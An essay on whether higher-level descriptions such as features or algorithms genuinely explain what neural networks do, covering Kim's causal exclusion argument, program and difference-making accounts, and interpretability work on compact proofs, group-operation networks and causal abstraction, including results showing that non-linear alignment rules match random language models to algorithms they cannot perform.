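Suppose a language model writes "Paris", and a pattern of activity inside it, called a feature, stands for France. The word's appearance on the screen is a physical event, and the voltages in the chip, with the rest of the hardware working, are enough to cause it. The feature is not identical to those voltages, because another chip could carry it with different ones. It is also not a second, independent cause, like an extra marksman, because it would not produce "Paris" without the voltages. So if the argument is sound, the feature does not help cause the word to appear.

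The same reasoning applies to the arithmetic, so multiplication wouldn't cause anything either. It is also unclear why the reasoning should stop at voltages, since many different arrangements of enormous numbers of electrons give the same voltage. Philosophers call this the drainage problem, because causal power seems to drain away to ever lower levels. Kim's answer, roughly, was that a whole can have causal powers of its own because of how its parts are arranged. That would let a transistor have causal powers, but a defender of features can then ask why a pattern of activity, which is also an arrangement of parts, shouldn't have them too.

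*Beyond Program Explanation* (Macdonald and Macdonald, 2007) separates the question of which event caused which (efficacy) from the question of which of the cause's properties mattered (relevance). The argument can blur the two. If a red hammer breaks a window, the blow caused the break and the hammer's colour was irrelevant. On their view, a mental event and the physical event underlying it are one event with both mental and physical properties. In the language model, the feature's being active and the voltages' having those values could likewise be a single event, which caused the output "Paris" however we describe it. We would still have to ask whether it mattered that the feature stood for France, or whether that was as irrelevant as the hammer's colour.

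The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* groups philosophers' replies to the argument by what they change, such as the account of events and properties or the account of causation. The replies most relevant to execution traces concern what it takes for one thing to cause or explain another.

### Process explanations and program explanations

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accept that only lower-level properties produce effects, but they argue that higher-level properties can also explain them. A process explanation follows the actual causes step by step, as a trace does. A program explanation cites a higher-level property whose presence ensures, or at least makes it probable, that some lower-level property is there to produce the effect.

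One of their examples is a closed glass flask that cracks because the water in it is boiling. The process explanation identifies the molecules that hit a weak spot hard enough to break it. But if those molecules had missed, others would soon have broken it, because boiling water has plenty of fast molecules. The program explanation cites the boiling and, unlike the process explanation, gives us reason to expect the next flask to crack too.

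Pettit's conditions, which Macdonald and Macdonald quote, fit the fable well. Whenever the higher-level property is present, some suitable lower-level property must be present. Most such lower-level properties must be of a kind that generally produces the effect, and the one actually present must have produced it. A string that codes a truth always has some particular pattern of bits, nearly all such patterns lead box B to a 1, and the pattern actually sent did so. The trace gives the steps from that string to the red light. The program explanation adds that a different truth would have had the same result through different steps.

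This probably doesn't answer Kim. Macdonald and Macdonald point out that program explanation leaves the uncomfortable conclusion in place, since higher-level properties still don't cause anything. They also ask how a property could "ensure" something without causing it. Loading software into a computer ensures that its circuits take certain states, but it does so by causing them to, and Pettit needs a relation that isn't causal. If having the higher-level property and having the lower-level one are two separate occurrences, the natural way for one to ensure the other is by causing it. If they are a single occurrence, as Macdonald and Macdonald prefer, then having the higher-level property causes whatever having the lower-level one does.

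Kim's account of "supervenient causation" holds that a higher-level property counts as a cause only because the physical property it depends on is one. Demeter (2002), in *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences*, reports that people on both sides have treated this as much the same view as program explanation, but argues that the two differ because they rest on different claims about how higher-level properties depend on lower ones. Either way, the disagreement is about what counts as a cause, and the scientists in the fable could accept either view and still learn the same thing from Al and Bo.

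### The ball on the screen

A more worrying objection is that, under program explanation, things that plainly cause nothing count as explanatory. *Playing Pong with the Mind?* (Boström, Leonhard and Steinmetz, 2016) applies it to the video game *Pong*, in which a ball bounces off paddles. In a software version, the computer stores the positions of the ball and paddles as numbers. When the stored positions overlap, the program reverses the ball's direction and then draws the next picture.

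The paddle and ball on the screen are patches of light, so the paddle does not push the ball back, though it looks as if it does. Still, whenever the picture shows a collision, the computer is almost certainly in some state that will produce a bounce. That looks very much like what Pettit's conditions require. Boström and colleagues conclude that Pettit's model either does not apply to the mind, or leads to the view that mental properties are just physical ones, or is compatible with epiphenomenalism, the view that the mind is a by-product of the brain and causes nothing.

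Pettit could reply that the stored numbers cause the picture, whereas an eraser's molecular structure constitutes its elasticity rather than causing it, so the picture was never a candidate. That reply is reasonable, but it would need more than the stated conditions, which require only that the higher-level property "non-causally involves" some lower-level one.

A more practical way to tell the cases apart is to change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. If we switch the monitor off and on again, we find that the ball has kept bouncing, so the picture fails this test. If we change the stored position of the paddle so that it no longer overlaps with the ball, the bounce does not happen. The overlap of stored positions therefore passes, even though it is a higher-level property that many patterns of voltage can encode. Truth also passes, because replacing a true sentence with a false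 one changes the colour of the light. So program explanation is worth keeping only if we add this test to it.

Researchers who study neural networks can easily make a mistake like treating the picture of the ball in *Pong* as a cause. They can often work out from a network's internal activity which country a text is about, but however accurately they do this, it does not show that later steps in the network use that information. To find out, they have to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

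### Scarlet, red and difference-making

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to bring the effect about but no more specific than that. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red and nothing else sees a scarlet target and pecks. Scarlet was sufficient, but crimson would have worked just as well, so "because it was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet". It would also be odd to say that the target's scarlet color prevented its redness from having any effect, since being scarlet is a way of being red.

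Yablo's idea gives a reason to doubt Kim's fourth premise. If a property and a more specific version of it don't compete as causes, a sufficient physical cause need not exclude a higher-level one. In the fable, the exact string is like the scarlet and truth is like the red. In a language model, the exact voltages are more specific still, because digital circuits treat a range of voltages as the same bit.

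Christian List and Peter Menzies turned a related thought into a direct reply to Kim in 2009. They take a cause to be a difference-maker. On their definition, M makes a difference to B if both of these are true:

- if M were present, B would be present;
- if M were absent, B would be absent.

P is the physical property that carried M on this occasion. Without P, M might well have been carried by some other physical property, and B would still have happened. P then fails the second condition, and M is the difference-maker. This reverses Kim's conclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. List and Menzies call such a relation insensitive to how M is realised. In other systems, a small physical change would have prevented B even with M still present. M and P can then both be difference-makers, and neither excludes the other. We can find out by experiment which kind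 of system we have.

Kim's defenders can answer that this changes the subject. Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, distinguishes an exclusion principle about sufficient causes from one about whether two properties can both be causes at all. Kim's third premise is also about sufficiency, since it requires that something physical be enough to bring the event about. If only difference-makers are causes, some physical events have no cause at the lowest level. List and Menzies accept this, but it will seem very strange to anyone who thinks a cause physically produces its effect. The two sides may be using "cause" for different relations, in which case Kim could be right about production and List and Menzies about difference-making.

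The result of List and Menzies's test also depends on which alternative we imagine. Suppose that button a has just sent "Whales don't fly" and the light has turned red. If somebody had pressed the button a moment later, the clock would have led box A to send another truth, and the light would still have been red, so the exact string made no difference in that comparison. But if somebody had flipped one bit on the way, misspelling the sentence, the light would almost certainly have been amber. List and Menzies ask us to consider the alternatives closest to what actually happened, but which one is closest depends on how we measure. The misspelled sentence is much closer if we count the bits that differ, while another truth is closer if we go by how the boxes normally work.

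### Franklin-Hall's variables problem

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, develops a general version of this difficulty. She criticizes James Woodward's what-if account, on which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Woodward used proportionality to argue that higher-level explanations are sometimes better. In his version, the values of the cause should match the values of the effect one to one.

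However, the account puts almost no restriction on causes, which only need to be able to take at least two values. One explanation of the pecking is that the target was red rather than not red. Franklin-Hall therefore compares this with the explanation that it was scarlet rather than cyan, a greenish blue. The second explanation is also perfectly proportional, because changing scarlet to cyan would have stopped the pecking and each colour goes with one result. People usually compare scarlet with "not scarlet" instead. That explanation isn't proportional, because crimson is not scarlet and the pigeon would still peck at it. Franklin-Hall argues that this choice of contrast biases the comparison against the low-level explanation.

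Her method works for any event that the what-if account can explain. We take the exact physical state that came before the event and pair it with another exact state that would have led to a different result. For a language model, the pair would be one full set of voltages that led to "Paris" and another that would have led to "Lyon". Proportionality gives us no reason to prefer an explanation that mentions France.

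An obvious repair is to require the cause to cover all the ways the effect might or might not have come about, which Franklin-Hall calls exhaustivity. Red rather than not red is then a better explanation than scarlet rather than cyan, because it covers every colour. But the pigeon would also peck if somebody fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated part of its brain. The most exhaustive explanation is that the pigeon saw red, or was fed, or was tickled, or had its brain stimulated, and so on. Likewise, an ecologist who explains a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes would have to say that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. We learn hardly anything about what happened from such an explanation.

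She then tries adding stability, which favours relationships that hold under a wide range of background conditions. This seems to count against the long list, because each item needs its own conditions. The pigeon needs light to see red, for example, and may need moving air to smell food. But we can write those conditions into the items, such as "a red target in good light" or "food with enough air moving". The resulting list fully satisfies proportionality, exhaustivity and stability, and is as stable as a law of physics, but no scientist would ever use it.

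The earlier objection from Franklin-Hall, that the what-if account favours detail, applies to a different kind of comparison. "Pressing the pedal makes the car go faster" leaves out how the engine works, whereas a description of the engine's parts also covers what would happen if one of them failed. By the same standard, a listing of box B's program and database, which is not a trace, would count as a better explanation than "it flashes red at truths", because it also covers what would happen if somebody deleted the entry about whales.

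Franklin-Hall thinks the what-if account needs a further limit on which variables are acceptable, but she does not conclude that high-level explanations are inferior. Philosophers could require "natural" properties, though that fits poorly with Woodward's wish to avoid metaphysics. They could appeal to human interests, as John Campbell does in preferring variables that we can currently manipulate. Or they could copy the variables that scientists use, which she says would turn the theory into a "puffed-up science report". In *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, she proposes weighing how abstract an explanation is together with how robust the factors it cites make the event.

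Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends the what-if account and argues that it already favours moderately abstract explanations, because they best balance specificity and generality. This matches how people react to the pigeon example, since the long list leaves out too much of what happened and "scarlet rather than cyan" covers too few cases. We still have to decide how much specificity to give up for more generality, and that seems to depend on what we want to know.

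### The question settles more than the theory does

Franklin-Hall's objection shows that the what-if account can't pick the right level of explanation by itself, but the objection is much weaker once somebody has asked a definite question. The scientists wanted to know why button a leads to red and button b to green, so the relevant alternatives are the strings that box A sends when somebody presses a button. An explanation that pairs one red string with one green string covers only two of these strings. An exhaustive explanation would add irrelevant possibilities, such as a short circuit that turns on the red light. An explanation based on whether the string is true or false covers the right range, apart from the rare cases where the databases disagree.

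Some other questions are better answered at the lower level. Suppose an engineer wants to know why the light went amber at four minutes past three, even though somebody had pressed button a as usual. The answer "The string was not a well-formed sentence" is correct but not very helpful. The engineer needs to know that electrical noise flipped a particular bit, which a record of the voltages on the wire would show.

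Even for the scientists' question, the what-if account cannot rule out an explanation that replaces truth with a list of every string that turns on the red light. The list gives the same answers as the phrase "sentences that box B takes to be true", without mentioning meaning. As Dennett says, the phrase is better because it is compact and lets people make new examples. These advantages depend partly on the reader, since the phrase would be useless to someone who knew no English. Elliott Sober held that completeness is objective but illumination is not, so a follower of his could say that the list is the real explanation and the phrase is a convenience. But the list is far too long for anyone to write down, and the record of any actual run contains only one entry from it. Anyone who defends the list must therefore give up the claim that the record explains the regularity.

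Even if every premise of Kim's argument is true, the argument shows that truth added nothing to what the electricity produced, and this does not restore that claim. The scientists already knew that the electricity was enough to produce each flash, but they were still looking for what the red strings had in common.

Researchers studying a trained network are in a worse position than these scientists, because no one like Al or Bo designed its features and can explain them. They have to propose a higher-level description themselves and test it by changing the network's inputs and internal activity. They also have to restrict how they match the description to that activity, because otherwise almost any description might fit.

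## A small network whose behaviour can be proved with or without checking every input

For a small enough network, researchers can test a proposed description by turning it into a mathematical proof about the network's answers. They can also write a proof without any description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a trace already proves that one input gives one output, since each line follows from earlier lines by a rule of arithmetic and anybody can check it by redoing the sums. Sixteen such traces would prove what the thirteen-number network does with every combination of 0s and 1s, but the fact that it compares pairs would not appear in any of them.

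### Sixteen divisions or one line of algebra

Typing the three digits of any row, column or diagonal of a calculator keypad, in either direction, and then the same digits in reverse gives a six-digit number. There are 16 such numbers, including 123321 and 147741, and all are divisible by 37.

We can prove this with 16 divisions: 123321 = 37 × 3333, 147741 = 37 × 3993, and so on. Or we can notice that the digits along any line of the keypad are equally spaced, so they have the form a, a + d, a + 2d. The number is then

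100000a + 10000(a + d) + 1000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a
= 111111a + 12210d
= 111(1001a + 110d)

and 111 = 3 × 37.

Both proofs are correct, but the algebra also covers numbers that don't come from lines on the keypad. It shows that a six-digit number that reads the same in both directions is divisible by 37 exactly when its first three digits are equally spaced. So 37 divides 135531, although 1, 3 and 5 do not form a line on the keypad, and it does not divide 124421, because 1, 2 and 4 are not equally spaced. The keypad matters only because the digits in each of its lines are equally spaced. One division might be enough for somebody who asked only about 147741, and the 16 divisions look like a coincidence only when we ask why they all give whole numbers.

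The philosopher Marc Lange, in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014), separates proofs that explain why a theorem holds from proofs that only show that it does. He holds that if a result has a notable symmetry, an explanatory proof must use it. Intellectual Mathematics' *Critique of Lange's theory of explanation* agrees with him that brute-force computations typically do not explain, but holds that other proofs are better the more easily a mind can take them in. On this view, whether a proof explains depends partly on the reader, as Elliott Sober held about illumination in general.

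Even a good explanation usually contains some plain calculation. *Explanation* (2023) gives the example 12345679 × 36 = 444444444. Multiplying it out proves the result, but it is more illuminating to see that 12345679 × 9 = 111111111 and then multiply both sides by 4. Multiplying by another digit instead of 4 gives a row of that digit. This doesn't explain why 12345679 × 9 gives a row of ones. Similarly, the explanation of the calculator numbers relies on checking that 111 = 3 × 37.

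Facts about numbers can also explain things that happen in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of trying to divide 23 strawberries equally among three friends. A record of each attempt would show only that it failed. The fact that 23 is not divisible by three explains why every attempt must fail, including those nobody has made.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

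Gross, Agrawal and colleagues looked for a similar saving in neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the procedures inside trained networks. The researchers trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4 possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Training used under 2.5 per cent of that number, and the trained networks were right on an average of 99.92 per cent of all lists.

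The researchers examined one network closely and confirmed that the others worked in much the same way. Attention, the part of a transformer that mixes information from different positions, gives each number in the list a share that rises steeply with its size. A number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number one smaller. The network then copies the numbers into its scores for the possible answers, in proportion to their shares. For the list 12, 40, 41, 7, about 77 per cent of the attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so 41 gets the highest score. The order of the list hardly matters. When the researchers set the position-dependent part of the attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

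The brute-force proof ignores all this. It runs the network on every list and counts the right answers, which takes about 140 trillion operations.

A compact proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a checking program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is an execution trace of that program run on one network's weights, which gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The trace makes up nearly all of the proof's length, but it records a different and much shorter computation than running the network on every input.

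One of these programs uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the network is right about certain simpler lists, it must also be right about lists that mix them. To verify the network on 12, 30, 41, 7, for instance, the program can check lists such as 12, 12, 41, 7 and 30, 30, 41, 7, which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 64^3 such combinations, about 262,000, with a few arrangements of each. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. Their sub-cubic proofs also use the finding that attention rises with the size of a number whatever the last number is, so they don't have to check every combination of three numbers.

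| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47, about 140 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| Cubic | 2^25, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21, about 2 million | 70.2% |

These figures are averages over the 151 networks. The researchers wrote 102 strategies; 100 of them were sub-cubic, and some of those guaranteed almost nothing.

### What a shorter proof costs

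The guarantee falls because a proof must assume the worst about whatever the account of the network leaves out. For example, the sub-cubic proofs count a list as a failure if its second-largest number is too close to the largest, as 40 may be to 41. The network may well get such a list right, but the simplified account is not enough to prove that it will. A guarantee of 70 per cent therefore does not mean that the network is wrong about the other 30 per cent, or that the account explains only 70 per cent of what the network does.

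Using the account better can raise the guarantee while keeping the proof about the same length. Gross and colleagues raised the guarantee of one sub-cubic proof from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent by using the fact that some quantities in the calculation barely vary. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee also tended to be higher for networks that fitted the account more closely. Across all the strategies, though, the proofs that used more understanding gave lower guarantees. Gross and colleagues explain this by comparing it to compression, since even a good short description of a network usually loses some detail.

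The reduction in computation matters more for longer lists. The researchers trained 604 further networks, some of which had to find the largest of 20 numbers. A brute-force proof for one of those would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, so nobody will ever have the full set of traces. The cubic proof guaranteed 88.4 per cent accuracy on average and took under two minutes.

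The proofs are more useful for testing whether attention and copying account for the networks' accuracy than for measuring that accuracy. Testing a sample of inputs gives a better figure, though without the guarantee of a proof, and Gross and colleagues used this method to estimate that the 20-number networks were 99.5 per cent accurate. Sampling does not test the explanation. The explanation did not come from the proofs, however, and Gross and colleagues say that they gained no qualitatively new insights from them.

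The account also fails to predict the network's mistakes. A network with 99.92 per cent accuracy gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million lists wrong, whereas "attend to the largest number and copy it" gives the right answer every time. A trace of one of those lists would show where a wrong number scored higher than the largest. Some mistakes may have a more general cause, because the copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7. But only 2,401 lists consist entirely of such numbers, so most of the mistakes probably have other causes.

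### Rival accounts of the same networks

A proof can also help researchers choose between conflicting accounts, and they have tried this on networks that learned group operations. A group is a set whose members we can combine in pairs, where every combination gives another member of the set and we can always undo it. The hours on a clock are a group under modular addition, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects are another, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

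Researchers had already found a procedure in networks that learned modular addition. The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets how far round the circle each step goes. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

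*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argued that this is a special case of something more general. On its account, the network represents each member of a group as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and compares the product with the matrix for every possible answer. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the set-up for rearrangements of five and six objects and concluded instead that the network works by elimination. For example, a neuron might respond to whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to position 3. If the rearrangement makes that move, the contributions from the two inputs cancel and the neuron stays near zero. Otherwise, the neuron becomes active and raises the scores of answers that do not make the move.

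Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks on the five-object group to try to reconcile the matrix and elimination accounts. They point out that the matrix account does not show how the network carries out the multiplication, and that the elimination account is compatible with many choices of weights, some of which would work badly. When they turned the elimination account into a proof, they had to assume the worst case for everything it left open, so the proof guaranteed only that each network's accuracy was at least 0 per cent.

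Their own account includes a detail that both earlier ones had missed. The weights in each part of the network come from a set of points that every rearrangement merely shuffles. In the most important case, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. An idealised network built exactly like this is so symmetrical that the right answer wins by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs. One forward pass of the idealised network is therefore enough to establish that margin. The checking program then works out how far the real network could depart from the ideal, and counts a pair of inputs as proved if

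margin of the right answer in the idealised network > largest possible error in the real one

This proof comes close to what Lange requires of an explanatory proof, because it relies mostly on the symmetry of the problem. It meets the critic's standard less well, because few people can picture a sphere in four dimensions.

The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. For about half of them it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues examined those networks and found many that did not fit the account and that they did not yet understand. Some, for instance, had no neurons for certain pairs of points.

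Unlike a trace of a finished network, the account also explains why networks learn one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another of the same size, a pattern Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had observed. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete set of pairs needs only 25 neurons for the common kind but 100 for the rare kind.

A failed proof is weak evidence against an account. The patterns that Stander and colleagues reported occur in all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, and a more skilful translation of their account into a proof might have guaranteed more. Interventions, in turn, can seem to support a wrong account. Stander and colleagues had tested their account by altering parts of the network. When Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network for which the elimination account could not be right, the results still seemed to support it. A high guarantee is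 much better evidence, because it shows that the real network stays close enough to the idealised one to give the same answers, but it does not rule out a different account that would support an equally good proof.

Wu and colleagues report that Yip and colleagues (2024) applied the method to modular addition. Yip's group found that the neurons together approximate the area under a curve by adding up slices, which let them bound the network's error in time that grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend compact proofs as a way to judge any step-by-step causal explanation of a network. They also say that getting useful guarantees for much larger networks is an open problem, and the evidence from these small cases may not carry over to such networks.

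### Compression that explains nothing

One possible lesson from the success of short proofs is that explaining something just means compressing it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, who connects understanding with compression. On this view, we understand a set of observations if we have a shorter description that lets us reproduce them or predict new ones. For example, a pendulum's equation of motion and starting position can replace a long table of its positions over time.

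They add that compression alone is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. A network's weights are a clearer example. Each of the four-number networks has about 8,300 weights, which are enough, together with the rules for running the network, to regenerate all 16.8 million traces. The weights compress the traces extremely well, but they are what the researchers were trying to understand.

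Gross and colleagues avoid this problem because they measure how much work a description saves rather than how much storage it needs. Somebody who has only the weights, or a zip file of the traces, still has to go through every list to find out how often the network is right. Knowing that attention favours large numbers saves nearly all of that work. On this measure, how good a description is depends on the question, since the same description might save no work on another.

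Even a short proof may explain nothing. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, is a cryptographic method of convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything about why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that "good explanations are compressions, not cryptography". Lange (2016) also lists brevity and explanatory power as separate virtues of a proof.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also score the trace against a list of virtues. The trace does well on accuracy, precision and causal detail, but badly on simplicity, connecting different inputs, predicting anything new and using general laws.

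This case against the trace is partly open to doubt. It treats the virtues as signs that an explanation is likely to be true, which is a sensible reason to prefer a simple hypothesis when we are unsure. But if we already know that a trace is accurate, simplicity cannot make it any more likely to be true. The case also will not persuade anyone who agrees with Sober that simplicity is only a convenience for readers. The objection from Dennett's black boxes is stronger, because it concerns what many runs have in common rather than how simple the record is.

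### When nothing shorter will do

Some behaviour has no short explanation. A network trained on random answers can memorise them, but it has no pattern to learn. If someone asks why it gives 7 for one input and 4 for another, we can only point to what it has stored. The higher-level description "it memorised a random table" still explains why the network does no better than chance on new inputs.

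Even when a network has learned a real procedure, parts of its computation can be hard to shorten. In the transformers that find the largest number, the attention depends on a product of four matrices, each of which is close to a much simpler matrix. The small differences have little effect on the actual product. But a proof that simplifies each matrix separately has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine, and this allowance is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee useless. The researchers could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but that means going back to the full arithmetic for that part. They also found no efficient way to shorten the copying step.

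Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable description of why such errors do not build up. If they are right, the arithmetic may be the best proof available for those parts of a network. This is hard to confirm in any given case, because no general method can find the shortest description of a set of data, and what looks like noise may be an unrecognised pattern.

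The best proof may also differ from the best explanation. If a fair coin is tossed a million times, about half the tosses will be heads. We can find the exact count only by going through the tosses, but their independence explains why it is close to half. Similarly, small, unrelated errors that mostly cancel could explain why noise rarely changes a network's answers, although this explanation guarantees nothing about a particular network. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with arguments about typical cases, which would allow explanations of this kind.

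The case for the trace as an explanation is stronger when the question is about one close decision. If two possible answers have almost the same score and the leftover errors decide between them, knowing what errors typically do cannot tell us which answer won. The general arguments in the compact proofs also treat the network's numbers as exact, whereas a computer rounds them. Gross and colleagues think that existing methods could close this gap, but they left it to future work. A trace records the rounded numbers that the computer used, so if rounding changed the result, the trace would show where.

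## A random network matched to an algorithm it cannot perform

Useful compact proofs exist only for very small networks, so researchers usually test an account of a larger one by changing its internal activity and watching the output. This requires a rule that matches the steps of a proposed procedure to activity inside the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that when they let this rule be complicated enough, language models with random weights passed the test perfectly for a procedure they cannot carry out. This is probably the best evidence for the physical story, because it suggests that descriptions above the hardware are too easy to fit to a network to be worth much.

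### One change at two levels

The test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple procedure is a faithful summary of a more detailed system. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with their network of thirteen numbers, which checks whether two pairs of inputs match. They compare the network with a circuit of three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ. Gate B1 compares the inputs A1 and A2, gate B2 compares A3 and A4, and gate C compares B1 with B2. C therefore outputs 1, meaning "yes", when both pairs match or neither does.

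This rule matches the network to the circuit:

- The inputs x1 to x4 stand for A1 to A4.
- The first two numbers in the first row stand for B1, which is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they are not.
- The other two numbers in that row stand for B2 in the same way.
- The output stands for C, which is 1 if the output is zero and 0 if it is positive.

The second row stands for nothing in the circuit. If p is the gap between x1 and x2, and q is the gap between x3 and x4, the network's output is

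y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

(The published example lacks the two minus signs, and without them the network would wrongly answer "no" when both pairs differ. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, include them in a larger version of the network.)

An interchange intervention runs a system on one input, the base, while setting part of it to the value it had on another input, the source. In this example, the part taken from the source is the check on the first pair:

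| Run | Network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 0, 1, 1 | first row 1, 0, 0, 0; output 0.01 ("no") | B1 = 0, B2 = 1, C = 0 ("no") |
| Source: 1, 1, 0, 1 | first row 0, 0, 0, 1; output 0.01 ("no") | B1 = 1, B2 = 0, C = 0 ("no") |
| Base, with the first check from the source | first row 0, 0, 0, 0; output 0 ("yes") | B1 = 1, B2 = 1, C = 1 ("yes") |

Both inputs give "no" on their own, yet the altered network answers "yes", as the circuit predicts. The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree like this under every intervention that the rule covers:

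τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the low-level system (the network), H is the high-level one (the circuit), and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's numbers into the circuit's values, and ω translates the intervention into a change to the circuit. So altering the network, running it, and translating the result must give the same values as making the corresponding change to the circuit and running it. An ordinary trace can't show whether this holds, because it records a run without any intervention.

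Trained networks rarely agree perfectly with a proposed algorithm, so researchers report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing would score about 50 per cent.

### Letting the rule bend

The thirteen-number network is easy to match because its builders put each check in its own pair of numbers, whereas training spreads information across many neurons. When Geiger's group trained a network on the same task, they could not match B1 and B2 to separate groups of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the activity of a layer, which means replacing its numbers with new ones, each a weighted sum of the old. This rotation is a linear map, and much of the research on features in language models assumes that a linear map is enough.

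Researchers find the rotation with a method called distributed alignment search. They start with an arbitrary rotation, carry out many interchange interventions, and adjust the rotation automatically until the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's. After training the rotation to produce this agreement, they measure the agreement on held-out examples and use it as evidence.

The definition of causal abstraction allows much stranger rules than rotations, provided they are reversible. Geiger and colleagues describe a shortcut circuit with the same four inputs and two intermediate values, D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first pair match. D2 is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in one step and copies to the output. Nothing depends on D1, and neither value records whether the second pair match.

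A simple rule nevertheless turns this into the circuit with three gates. It defines B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 whenever D1 and D2 are equal. This gives the right value for B2. For instance, if the first pair match and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. But to set B1 to 1, an experimenter can't just hold D1 at 1, because the output ignores D1. The experimenter must also rewire D2 so that it compares only the second pair. If we allow this rewiring, the shortcut circuit counts as making a comparison that it never makes separately.

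### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter and his co-authors proved that a loose enough rule always exists, given five assumptions:

- Somebody could in principle number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is true of finite texts.
- No layer of the network loses any information about the input.
- For each layer and each possible answer, some pattern of activity in that layer would lead to that answer.
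- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network already does the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that performs the task, some reversible rule matches the network to it perfectly. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable and give evidence for some of them. They proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly loses no information, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two that produced the same activity.

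The proof puts the algorithm into the rule. Each text produces its own pattern of activity in a layer, so the rule can work like a lookup table, matching each pattern to the value the algorithm would have at that point. An intervention combines values from different texts in a way the network never does by itself. To each such combination, the rule assigns an unused pattern of activity from which the later layers happen to produce the algorithm's answer. There are always enough unused patterns if the numbers are infinitely precise.

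In this match, the network supplies only a distinct label for each input and a way of producing each answer, and the rule supplies everything in between. Sutter and colleagues call the match a form of "extreme overfitting", meaning the rule fits the cases it covers without capturing anything general.

The last assumption also limits the theorem to rival algorithms for a task the network already does. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a network that gets the answers wrong, and is narrower than the slogan "any network can be matched to any algorithm". The experiments went beyond this limit.

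### Perfect scores from untrained models

The researchers used Pythia, a family of open language models available at many stages of training. The models had to complete a short story about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks in one internal step whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The match succeeds only if copying the right part of the model's activity from one story into another switches the model's answer whenever the algorithm's answer would switch.

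With a non-linear rule (a small reversible neural network), interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent in untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million weights. These models had random weights and could not do the task. The two smallest never learned it, even after full training. The rule still matched them to the algorithm, but less accurately than before training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that training made the information in those models harder for the rule to extract.

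The largest model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear rule with eight layers had nearly perfect accuracy from the random starting point onwards, so its score did not show when the model learned the task. A linear rule's accuracy roughly followed the model's performance during training and was nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

Small networks trained on a harder version of the matching task, in which each of the four inputs is a list of four numbers, gave a similar result. Linear rules could find the two checks in the first two layers but did much worse in the third. This difference, which looks like evidence about where the network keeps the information, vanished with a non-linear rule. Even in untrained networks, the most complex rule scored over 80 per cent.

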